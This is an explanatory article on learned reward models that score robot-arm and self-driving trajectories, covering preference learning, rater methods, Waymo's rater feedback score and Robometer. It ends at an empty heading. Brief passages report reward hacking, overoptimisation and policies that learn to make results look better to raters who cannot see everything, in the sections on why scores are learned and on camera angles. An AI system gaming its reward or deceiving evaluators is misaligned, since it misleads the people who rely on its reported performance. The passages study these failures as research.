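# Learned reward models for choosing robot and vehicle trajectories

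## What a learned score for robot motion is

A reward model for robot motion is a neural network that takes in a movement, planned or already made, and returns a score for how good it is. Engineers train the model on people's judgements of motion, or on records of robots succeeding and failing. They use the score to choose which movement a machine makes, or to change the movements it tends to make.

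In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a small cabinet. An attempt counted as a success only if that drawer slid out at least 54 millimetres. The arm could fail by pulling the upper drawer instead, or by closing its gripper a few centimetres short of any handle. A simulator can measure how far a drawer moves, but an ordinary kitchen has no sensor in each drawer, so a reward model has to pick out the best attempt from camera images. It can easily make mistakes. Robometer, a recent reward model, scored an attempt that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues call such an attempt a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot does the instructed action to an object the instruction did not name.

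### The basic terms

"Mechanical agent" is a phrase from patent texts. *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents To Learn Farsighted Behaviors*, a Google patent application (Hafner, Lillicrap and Norouzi, 2021), uses it for an agent that acts in the real world, such as "a robot or an autonomous or semi-autonomous land, air, or sea vehicle". The phrase distinguishes these machines from software agents, which the application also covers.

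In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind calls its most capable robot model. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, humanoids running the model sorted car parts with 96% success, though the company did not disclose the number of trials (凤凰网科技, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Success was 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026). Waymo's driverless cars completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Since October, anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail one (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

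A trajectory is a sequence over time. For a motion planner, it is a list of positions, or waypoints, that a robot arm will pass through. In reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error using rewards, it is more often a sequence of observations and actions, written (o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁) and so on.

A policy maps what the machine observes to what it does next. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines it as a mapping from states to probability distributions over actions. Because its actions are drawn from a distribution, such a policy can produce several different motions from the same starting point, and a score can choose among these candidates. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. They often output a short run of future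 actions at once, called an action chunk.

A reward is a number for one step of behaviour. The usual aim in reinforcement learning is a policy π that maximises the expected total

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward models as "proxies of the desired objectives", and they include rewards that an engineer wrote by hand. In robotics the term usually means a learned function, which may score each step or give one number to a whole motion. Driving papers often call it a scorer. Manipulation papers call it a verifier when it ranks actions before the robot carries them out.

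### Why engineers learn the score instead of writing it

A classical motion planner already has a kind of score, written by an engineer, that favors reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and perhaps keeping the path short. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik et al., 2013) gives examples of what such a score leaves out. A household robot should carry a glass of water upright, smoothly and away from electronic devices. A robot at a supermarket checkout should keep a kitchen knife well away from people and move heavy items around fragile ones, not over them, even where the straight line is shorter. These rules depend on where the robot works and what is nearby, so an engineer can hardly write them all into a planner beforehand.

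Even with a complete list of criteria, an engineer would still have to decide how to trade them off. Abbeel and Ng give the example of highway driving, where a driver balances following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. A written reward needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they were not confident that they could specify the weights. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Yu and colleagues add that a badly designed reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gets reward through behaviour that nobody intended.

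Robots and vehicles cannot always learn to move by copying people. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that following an expert's recorded path would fail on a highway, since the traffic differs every time. Some machines are also hard to demonstrate on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, mention robots with many joints and a shape unlike a human body. Jain and colleagues describe a similar problem with robot arms, where the demonstrator has to consistently supply both the position of the hand and the configuration of the whole arm at every moment.

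Copying has a more basic limit when a robot must choose between motions, because a demonstration shows one good motion and doesn't rank the others. Jain and colleagues describe a Baxter robot, a research and factory machine with two arms, that has to move a flower vase from one side of a checkout counter to the other. In the cramped space, it must either contort its arm or tilt the vase. A contorted arm may be harmless for the moment but would cause trouble if the robot had to pack the vase next. A person wouldn't choose to demonstrate either motion, but the robot still has to make one of them. A score can rank the two, at least if its training included some information about tilted vases and awkward grips.

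This is an argument against copying actions directly, but demonstrations can still be evidence of what the score should be. The field began by using them this way.

### From expert demonstrations to comparisons of clips

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This reverses the usual problem of finding behaviour for a given reward. The problem is ill-posed, as Yu and colleagues put it, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

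Abbeel and Ng found a way to live with this. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where the features φ might record whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. The value of a policy is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) holds the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
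2. Train a new policy that is optimal for those weights, and add it to the set.

The loop stops when no choice of weights gives the expert a margin larger than a small number ε. Some mixture of the policies then has feature totals within ε of the expert's. Its value is therefore within ε of the expert's under any weights of the permitted size, including the true weights, which remain unknown.

Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that the weights their algorithm finds may be wrong. This does little harm if the aim is a policy that performs about as well as the expert, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the weights to rank new motions, because the guarantee covers only the policy, not the accuracy of the score elsewhere.

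Jain and colleagues studied the problem for robot arms in 2013 and asked much less of the user, who never has to produce the best trajectory or even know what it is. They assumed that the user has a hidden score s*(x, y) for each trajectory y in a situation x. The robot estimates this score as s(x, y; w) = w·φ(x, y), where φ gives the trajectory's features and w their weights. A planner samples a set of trajectories, the robot ranks them by estimated score, and the user either lets it carry out the top-ranked trajectory y or supplies a somewhat better one, ȳ. After a correction, the algorithm shifts the weights in the direction φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y), towards the features of the improved trajectory and away from those of the one it replaced.

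They measured performance by regret, the average gap in the user's hidden score between the best trajectory and the one the robot chose. Under their assumptions, the upper bound on regret falls at the same rate as it would if the user supplied optimal demonstrations. They tested the method on 16 grocery checkout tasks with a Baxter. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), Jain, Sharma and colleagues also ran this kind of learning on a second robot, the PR2.

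The method's main weakness was its features, which the 2013 team designed by hand. They used pairs of object properties, such as heavy, fragile, sharp or hot, plus 75 numbers describing the arm's posture, the object's movement and its distance from nearby surfaces. They also assumed that the robot had complete knowledge of its surroundings. If people cared about something the features did not capture, the robot could not learn it from any amount of feedback.

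In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-made features with a deep neural network. Their method runs three processes at the same time. A policy produces trajectories and trains to increase the reward the network predicts. People watch pairs of one- to two-second clips from those trajectories and mark which they prefer, that the two are equal, or that they cannot compare them. The reward network trains on these answers to give a higher total reward to the clip people are more likely to prefer. As the policy changes, it supplies new clips to judge.

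Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. With 700 comparisons per task, the policies performed nearly as well across eight simulated robotics tasks as ones trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

Christiano and colleagues credited Akrour and others with using the same basic approach to learning a reward from preferences in 2012. They said their own contribution was extending it to deep networks and harder behaviour, though all of their robots were simulated. Short clips helped make this possible, because they estimated that judging whole trajectories would have taken about ten times as much human time per data point. But in the Atari game Qbert, the method never got past the first level with human judges, and the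 researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to evaluate.

### From observation to movement

When a machine uses a score to pick its next motion, the work runs in this order:

1. The sensors record the scene. For an arm this means camera images and usually joint positions.
2. A policy or planner generates candidates, several motions for the same situation. For the drawer these might be a dozen different reaches and pulls.
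3. The reward model gives each candidate a number.
4. The system selects a candidate, normally the one with the highest number.
5. Software converts the selected motion into control commands, the signals that the machine's low-level controller receives. Hafner and colleagues list joint torques for a robot, and steering, braking and acceleration for a vehicle.
6. The machine executes the commands, or the first few of them, and the cycle starts again with new observations.

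Picking from a fixed set like this is ranking. Jain and colleagues note that once the candidates exist, finding the best one amounts to sorting them. Of the three uses of a score, ranking is the one where a poor score can do the least damage, because it can only select something the policy or planner already proposed. For the same reason, ranking cannot help if every proposal is bad.

Search looks for new motions with high scores. Jain and colleagues suggested in a footnote that an engineer could give the learned cost to a trajectory optimiser such as CHOMP, which improves a path by repeatedly adjusting it. The optimiser can then reach motions unlike any in the reward model's training data, and there is less reason to trust the scores of those motions.

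Fine-tuning changes the policy so that it produces high-scoring motions more often. Christiano and colleagues did this with their simulated robots. Luo and colleagues did it with the drawer, where training against Robometer made both correct openings and wrong-object failures more common. Fine-tuning builds the score's errors into the policy, where they remain after the reward model is removed. Search and fine-tuning especially risk overoptimisation, which means raising a learned score past the point where it still tracks what people want.

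### Scoring a plan and scoring a recording

In the six steps, the score arrives before the machine moves, but many reward models score a motion only after it has happened. In the drawer experiments, Robometer received eight camera frames from a finished attempt and returned a probability that the attempt had succeeded, so its score came too late to stop the robot from opening the wrong drawer.

Scoring a plan can prevent a bad motion, but the score depends on a forecast of what will happen. A planned path may keep a vase upright, for example, while the real gripper slips. Scoring a recording uses the actual outcome, as far as the camera captured it, but comes too late to stop the motion, so it is naturally suited to fine-tuning and sorting data. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) trained a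 reward function for a new task on human annotations. They then used it to score all their stored robot recordings, so that even those collected for other tasks became training data for the new one.

A middle course is to predict the recording. Hafner and colleagues describe a system that trains one network to forecast how a compressed description of the scene will change after each action, and a second to predict the reward at each forecast step. The policy can then train on predicted trajectories, which reduces wear on the real machine. However, errors can enter through the forecast as well as the reward, and a trajectory may score highly only because the system predicted that a drawer would open when it would in fact have stuck.

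## Collecting human judgements of motion

Engineers can label some motion without asking anyone to rate it. A simulator can record success, another AI model can grade a video, and a safety driver who grabs the wheel has already given a judgement. The quality of all other labels depends on what engineers show people, what question they ask and how the software records the answer.

### Choosing between two clips

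The simplest question to ask a rater is which of two motions is better. Christiano and colleagues gave the preferred clip a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, or gave each one half for a tie. They discarded pairs that raters could not compare. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

People can quickly say which of two motions they prefer, but each answer contains little information. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) notes that a choice gives at most one bit. "The first is better" is the same answer whether the first motion was slightly smoother or the second knocked a pan off the stove.

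People judge inconsistently when two motions are almost the same. An "about equal" button helps, but some people overuse it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, annotators declared ties between 0% and 25.7% of the time. Those who declared more ties tended to agree less with the group, so a tie can mean that two items are equal or that the annotator missed a difference.

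A short clip can end before the consequences of a motion are visible. If a gripper leaves a cup half over the edge of a table, a two-second clip may stop before the cup falls. The clips that Christiano and colleagues asked raters to compare also generally started from different situations, so a rater might have preferred one because the robot started closer to its goal, even if it moved badly.

Camera angles can also mislead raters. From the front, a gripper that closes three centimetres short of a drawer handle may look as if it is holding the handle. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses mathematically what happens when training wrongly assumes that raters see everything. The policy can learn to make its results look better than they are, or to put effort into looking good even when this makes it worse at the task. Even if engineers know exactly what the raters could see, several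 different rewards may fit the answers equally well, and collecting more answers from the same viewpoint may never show which reward is correct, so the obvious remedy is to add cameras.

### Ratings and sliders

A numerical rating requires viewing only one motion at a time, and it can record that two motions were both bad, which a forced choice cannot. But people use scales differently. When annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* scored images from 1 to 5, their personal averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave extreme scores (1 or 5) 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Annotators who compared pairs agreed more closely. The correlation between each person's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons, and from 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. The study used images, but people are unlikely to use a scale more uniformly for robot videos.

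Wilde and colleagues tried a middle course. Their user sees two paths, P and Q, and moves a slider between −1 (strongly prefer Q) and 1 (strongly prefer P). They assume that, apart from some random noise, the slider position is

ψ = (r(P) − r(Q)) / β,

cut off at −1 and 1. Here r is the person's hidden reward, and β is the difference in reward at which that person pushes the slider all the way. Some people reach the end for a small difference and others almost never do, so the algorithm estimates this habit along with the reward.

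When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it is in this method, a slider answer gives more information than a plain choice. Choosing trajectory P over trajectory Q rules out every set of weights that would favour Q, but leaves a whole region of possible weights. A noiseless slider answer of 0.4 narrows them further because it gives an equation that the weights must satisfy.

Wilde and colleagues tested the slider with 18 people in one study and 14 in another, all watching videos of a Fetch robot serving a drink. After ten questions per method, rewards learned from the slider predicted participants' later answers significantly better than rewards learned from choices with an "about equal" option. However, when participants rated the motion that each learned reward picked as best, there was no significant difference. Participants also found the slider slightly harder to use and no more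 expressive. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a more complex task might be needed to show a difference.

### Describing a change in words

A person can also watch one motion and type what should change, such as "move farther from the stove". Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, used such sentences to train a reward model. They first trained networks to represent trajectories and sentences in the same space, so that adding a sentence's representation to a trajectory's gives the representation of an imagined, improved trajectory. The reward model then learns to score the improved trajectory above the one the person saw, and above trajectories with other changes, because the person could have asked for those changes and didn't.

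Ten people tried both methods on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 answers in words and 20 by comparing motions, and half started with words. In a survey afterwards, language scored 23.9% higher on average across the questions. Each answer in words also took 11.3% less time, including typing, because there was only one motion to watch. Nine people called language time-efficient, and one said the same of comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient.

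The 23.9% reflects how people felt about the process, such as how fast the robot seemed to adapt, not a gain in task success. After every five answers, participants also rated the trajectory that scored highest under the learned reward, which is better evidence about the motion. These ratings were significantly higher with language over the session. However, the study was small and all participants were told to avoid the pan, so it provides little evidence about people who want different things.

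Before the first user arrived, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) also had to record 321 trajectories and prepare 496 sentences about three features they had chosen: speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, they give an example of a remark that the method cannot yet handle: "Be careful around that stove." A person would understand it, but it doesn't specify whether the arm should slow down, move higher or keep away. They also tested an algorithm that chooses which motion to show next. It raised average survey scores by 8.31% over random choice but did not significantly improve the motions' ratings.

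### Corrections and demonstrations

Someone standing next to a robot arm can teach it by moving it by hand. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey describe a worker teaching an arm to attach a chair leg. The worker first guides the arm through the whole job, which gives the robot an outline of the task. When the robot then tries alone and holds the leg at the wrong angle, the worker pushes it straight, which gives the robot finer detail about that part of the motion. Later, the worker can rank several of the robot's attempts.

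Mehta and Losey turn all of this feedback into comparisons. For each motion the person made, their software generates slightly deformed versions and trains the reward model to score the original higher. Unlike the slider method, their method doesn't require a list of features.

Physical teaching requires a person who can move the arm well. If a worker's hand shakes, or the arm is heavy and the path comes out crooked, the software will still treat that path as better than a straighter one nearby. This method also takes a person's time at the machine, and it can't be used on recorded motion or on a car in traffic.

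### When one answer has to cover several criteria

All of these methods can suffer from an unclear question. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) includes a careful study in which ten people compared robot clips without knowing which method had produced them. They were asked to consider whether the behaviour was reasonable, whether the trajectory was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether the clip would be good training data, and then gave a single preference. If one clip was safer and the other more repeatable, a reader could not tell from that preference which quality the person had cared about.

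*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Two sensible people could disagree about which attempt was better, and one person could answer differently on different days. In a reward model's training data, such answers look contradictory when they may not be, since everyone might agree that the first attempt was less hygienic and the second less successful.

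Annotators watch two complete attempts side by side and choose the better one separately for each of several criteria, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. They can also mark the two as equivalent on a criterion, in which case the software drops that label. For some tasks the researchers fixed the list of criteria. For the toast task, annotators wrote their own, and they made more than 1,477 judgements under 41 labels across 295 pairs of videos. A single reward model takes a video and the name of a criterion and returns a score for that criterion.

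The policy also keeps the scores separate. The team added each attempt's scores to the robot's instruction and trained the policy to reproduce the attempt, so an operator can ask for, say, high hygiene and moderate speed at run time.

They tested this on a Franka arm with 20 attempts per method on each task:

| Task | Separate criteria | One overall preference, similar labelling effort | Copying demonstrations and successful attempts |
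|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate the toast | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The second column matters because a pair of videos yields several labels under the new method and only one under the old. To make the comparison fair, Torne and colleagues collected far more overall preferences, such as 1,492 for the toast, so the number of labels alone can't explain the gap. The cube task favours their method by design because it tests whether an operator can steer the robot to one of three bowls. Without that task, the averages are 73%, 39% and 40%, still a large difference. A simulated task of putting two objects away in the right order gave a weaker result, 84% against 79%, with overlapping error ranges.

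Separate questions are also cheaper per label, by a factor of about 1.85, because annotators can answer several after one viewing. They let the criteria change as the robot improves. When the robot folded shorts, annotators first judged whether each fold happened, and later assessed wrinkles and alignment.

Somebody still has to decide how much speed to give up for hygiene. Torne and colleagues move that decision from the annotator, who made it implicitly in every answer, to whoever sets the target scores when the robot runs. This is an improvement because the decision is now visible and can change without retraining.

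### How Waymo's raters score driving

For cars, the best-documented ratings come from Waymo. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, selected for rare and difficult events such as a flock of birds on the road.

A rater first watches the whole segment and finds the critical moment, roughly the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has begun to respond. Software proposes up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds and narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater picks three, at least one of which must be good driving, and scores each from 0 to 10.

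Every trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. Raters can subtract more when several faults occur together. This makes the criteria explicit, but it also fixes their relative weights. Under the basic deductions, a trajectory with only a safety violation scores 8, the same as one that brakes unnecessarily and makes inefficient progress. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum score for a safe and feasible trajectory.

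Raters cannot score every path that a new driving model might propose. The rater feedback score therefore grades a new trajectory by its closeness to the three they did score:

1. Take the new trajectory's position after 3 seconds and after 5 seconds.
2. Draw a rectangle around each rated trajectory's position at the same times. At 3 seconds it reaches 4 metres forwards and backwards and 1 metre to each side. At 5 seconds the limits are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. The rectangles shrink at lower speeds, to half these limits below 1.4 metres per second.
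3. If the new position is inside a rectangle, it earns that trajectory's full rating, s. If it is outside, it earns s × 0.1^(d − 1), where d is the forward or sideways error divided by its limit, whichever is larger.
4. Keep the best result among the three rated trajectories at each time, average the two times, and raise any total below 4 to 4.

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second, and the raters gave 10 to a trajectory that slows gently and 7 to one that brakes hard. After 3 seconds, the new trajectory is 3 metres behind the gentle one, which is inside the rectangle, so it earns 10. After 5 seconds it is 9 metres behind, so d is 9/7.2 = 1.25 and the gentle trajectory gives 10 × 0.1^0.25, or about 5.6. But if the new trajectory is inside the hard-braking rectangle at that point, it earns 7 instead. The final score is then (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5, although no rater saw a trajectory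 that starts like the gentle one and ends like the hard-braking one.

### What the rater feedback score leaves out

The formula does not cover the path between the two times. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that a trajectory can drift in between and keep its score. They also warn that taking the best of three lets a model fit whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. When they used the score for training, they checked the trajectory at each second from 1 to 5 and replaced the maximum with an average weighted towards the higher ratings.

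The minimum score of 4 hides differences among bad trajectories. A model gets 4 if it turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left, or if it copies a trajectory the raters gave 2 and the other two are far away. A good fourth option that no rater selected also gets 4, because the formula scores a trajectory by its distance from the rated ones.

The score is also open-loop: the car never drives the new trajectory, so nobody reacts to it. The raters could see what the surrounding traffic did next, but a different manoeuvre might have made a cyclist stop or another driver pull out. *WOD-E2E* (2026), a supplement to the conference version of the paper, reports a check on this in a simulator where other road users react. The best trajectory by rater feedback score matched the best by the simulator's measures, such as collisions and progress, 82% of the time. For the usual measure, average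 distance from the recorded drive, the figure was 51%.

This matters when models' scores are close. Waymo ranks entries on its public leaderboard by this score, averaged over 11 types of scenario. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports 7.96 on the validation set, against 7.91 for the best earlier system. Lu and colleagues report a score of 8.13 for the recorded drives. A lead of 0.05 is weak evidence that one model would drive better than another.

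### Whose judgement counts

People agree well when the question is concrete. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), two annotators who independently labelled robot failures agreed 92.5% of the time. Such percentages can overstate agreement when nearly every case gets the same label, because annotators would often agree by chance. Nearly every episode in *VABench* (2026) passed on one criterion, and all three annotators agreed on 97.41% of episodes, but kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was only 0.723. *VABench* argues that kappa is too harsh in such cases, which is a good reason to report both numbers.

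People may judge a motion differently because their tastes differ or because some of them made errors. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of personal preferences about robot behaviour, treats differences between participants as real differences in preference. To find careless answers, it checks whether the same participant answers a question the same way twice. Researchers who ask each question only once, of one person, cannot distinguish taste from error.

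Waymo's scores come from trained raters looking at a screen, not from people riding in the car or crossing in front of it. A passenger may want a smooth, prompt ride, while a pedestrian wants the car to stop early and obviously. The same conflict arises in a factory between an operator who wants a fast robot arm and a colleague who works beside it.

Averaging does not resolve this. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian who is waiting at the kerb, and two people rate three motions from 0 to 10:

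| Motion | Passenger | Pedestrian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 9 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Slow down without stopping | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Stop | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |

Slowing down without stopping has the highest average score, but it is neither person's first choice and may leave the pedestrian unsure whether to cross. The result also depends on how each person uses the scale. If the passenger favours the ends and gives 10, 5 and 0, the averages become 5.5, 5.0 and 4.5, and the car keeps going even though neither person's order of preference has changed.

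Pairwise choices avoid the problem with scales, but pooling them can hide disagreement between raters. If half the raters share this passenger's preferences and half share this pedestrian's, the group will split evenly on every pair of motions. A reward model trained on the pooled answers would give all three motions the same score, just as it would if the raters had no preference.

A robot in one person's kitchen can learn that person's preferences, but a vehicle's motion on a street affects both the passenger and the pedestrian. Even with a separate reward model for each, the company would still have to decide how much weight to give each score.

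## Training the reward model and measuring its accuracy

A reward model has to give a score to a single motion, but a comparison records only which of two motions a person preferred. Most methods that learn from comparisons infer the scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It treats each comparison as noisy evidence about the difference between the two motions' hidden scores.

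### From a comparison to a loss

Suppose the reward model gives trajectory A a total score of r(A) and trajectory B a total of r(B), where each total is usually the sum of the rewards for the steps in the clip. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the network to make the answers people actually gave more probable. The loss for one pair is

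L = −[ y ln P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) ln P(B ≻ A) ],

where y is 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if they preferred B, and one half for a tie.

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the person does prefer A, and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if they prefer B. The slope of the loss, which sets how strongly training moves the two scores, equals the probability the model assigned to the opposite answer. The expected answer, A, therefore pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.31, while the surprising answer, B, pushes them together with a strength of 0.69.

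If the model gives A a 99.9% chance and the rater picks B by mistake, the loss is 6.9, and a few such mistakes can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues limit this effect by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This replaces the model's probability P with 0.9P + 0.05, so every answer has a probability of at least 5% and no single loss exceeds 3.0.

The formula also implies that if people prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, they should prefer A to C 83% of the time. Raters' actual answers may not fit this pattern. If raters judge one pair on hygiene and the next on success, they can as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

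### Why comparisons cannot set a pass mark

Add a constant c to both scores, and the prediction becomes

exp(r(A) + c) / (exp(r(A) + c) + exp(r(B) + c)).

Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every term by exp c, which cancels. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 therefore give the same 69% probability as 101.2 and 100.4 or −4.8 and −5.6. The loss is also the same, so no number of comparisons can determine which set of scores is right.

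An unknown constant added to every score does no harm when a robot only has to pick the best of twelve reaches for a drawer handle, because it leaves their order unchanged. It becomes a problem when the robot must decide whether the best reach is good enough to carry out. If all twelve would miss the handle, one still ranks first, and its score doesn't show that it would miss. To set a threshold, engineers need judgements with an absolute meaning, such as "this attempt succeeded".

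When two clips differ in length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the difference between their total rewards. For example, an extra 0.1 per step adds 2 to the total for a 20-step clip and 3 to the total for a 30-step clip, which changes the difference by 1.

Human comparisons constrain the size of the difference between two trajectories' scores. If trajectory A scores 1.2 and trajectory B scores 0.4, doubling both scores raises the predicted preference for A from 69% to 83%. But the difference measures how consistently people choose A, not how much better A is. If nearly everyone slightly prefers the smoother of two good motions, the model learns a large gap between their scores, possibly as large as the gap between a good motion and one that knocks a pan off the stove.

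### Robometer's three losses

The reward model Robometer combines comparisons with labels that have a fixed meaning. It is the model that scored the wrong drawer as highly as the right one in Luo and colleagues' experiments. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including videos of people in their kitchens. Most are successful demonstrations. About 140,000 come from collections that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those are from simulators.

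The team started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. During training, the model receives an instruction and eight frames from each of two videos. The fixed number of frames stops it from treating a video's length as a sign of quality. After each frame of the first video, the model estimates progress and success using only the frames so far. After both videos, it predicts which one better carries out the instruction. After training, it needs only one video to estimate progress and success.

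The total loss is a plain sum:

L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success.

For progress, the target at frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames is t/T, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. This target is easy to compute but assumes steady progress. If a robot spends the first half of the video lining up its gripper, the target reaches 0.5 before the robot touches the drawer. The network predicts a probability for each of ten bins between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of the bin values weighted by those probabilities.

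The success target is 0 before the task is complete and 1 afterwards. The team left out frames just before completion because they are visually ambiguous. Operators often let the recording run on after the task ended, so the team watched ten recordings from each source and marked the finish, which was typically 80% to 95% of the way through. Where the endings varied too much, they used the recordings only for comparisons.

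The preference loss is the same kind of cross-entropy as in the Bradley-Terry method, but the network processes both videos together instead of scoring them separately, so it can compare details directly. The separate progress and success outputs are still necessary because a joint comparison may not correspond to any pair of individual scores. They also provide the absolute scale that comparisons lack, with 1 meaning that the task is done.

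### Making pairs without annotators

Nobody compared these videos by hand. Liang and colleagues' software builds the pairs so that it already knows the answer, in three ways:

1. Better against worse. It takes two attempts at the same instruction, such as an expert's success and a robot's failure, and labels the success as preferred. If people have given both attempts partial scores, the higher score wins.
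2. Wrong instruction. It takes videos of two different tasks and keeps only one of the instructions. The matching video wins, and the other gets a progress target of zero throughout, however well the robot moved.
3. Rewound video. It takes part of a successful demonstration and plays some of it backwards, so that an opened drawer slides shut again. The forward version wins, and the progress targets fall during the reversal.

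Rewinding is useful because nobody needs to record a failure or estimate how much progress it lost. However, all three kinds of pair are about completing the task. They wouldn't teach the model that a robot shouldn't pick up toast with its gripper fingers, unless a dataset counted that as a failure. Robometer's "preference" is therefore much narrower than the human preferences in Torne and colleagues' study.

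The wrong-instruction pairs should help with wrong-object failures. In tests on new recordings, Robometer picked the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. But these pairs mostly contrast quite different tasks, such as folding a towel and moving a banana. Opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one is a much subtler mistake, which may be why Luo and colleagues still found it.

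### Measuring accuracy

Researchers use several measures of a reward model's accuracy, and they can disagree about which model is better. Suppose two models score three attempts to open a drawer from 1 to 5:

| Attempt | True score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper misses the handle | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Drawer opens halfway | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Drawer opens fully | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted score and the true score. It is 1.0 for Model A and 0.67 for Model B, so B looks better.

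Rank correlation measures only order and ignores the distances. Kendall's τ, in the version Liang and colleagues use, is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Model A scores 1, while Model B scores 0.67 because it ties the half-open drawer with the fully open one. A robot choosing between those two attempts would do better with A, despite its larger errors. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. Random guessing gives a τ of about 0.

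Separation is the difference between the average final scores of successes and failures. Here it is 2 points for Model A and 4 for Model B. A larger separation leaves more room to set a threshold between the two groups, but the averages don't show whether a few failures score above that threshold.

Researchers also check whether the predicted score rises over time in videos of successful attempts. This is a weak test by itself, since a model could pass it by raising its score steadily whatever the robot does. Liang and colleagues' results on RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections, suggest that this can happen. After they trained the ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B on RoboFAC, its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with time but a τ of only 0.10. Robometer, without training on RoboFAC, had a lower correlation of 0.65 with time but a much better τ of 0.44.

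### What preferences and failures add

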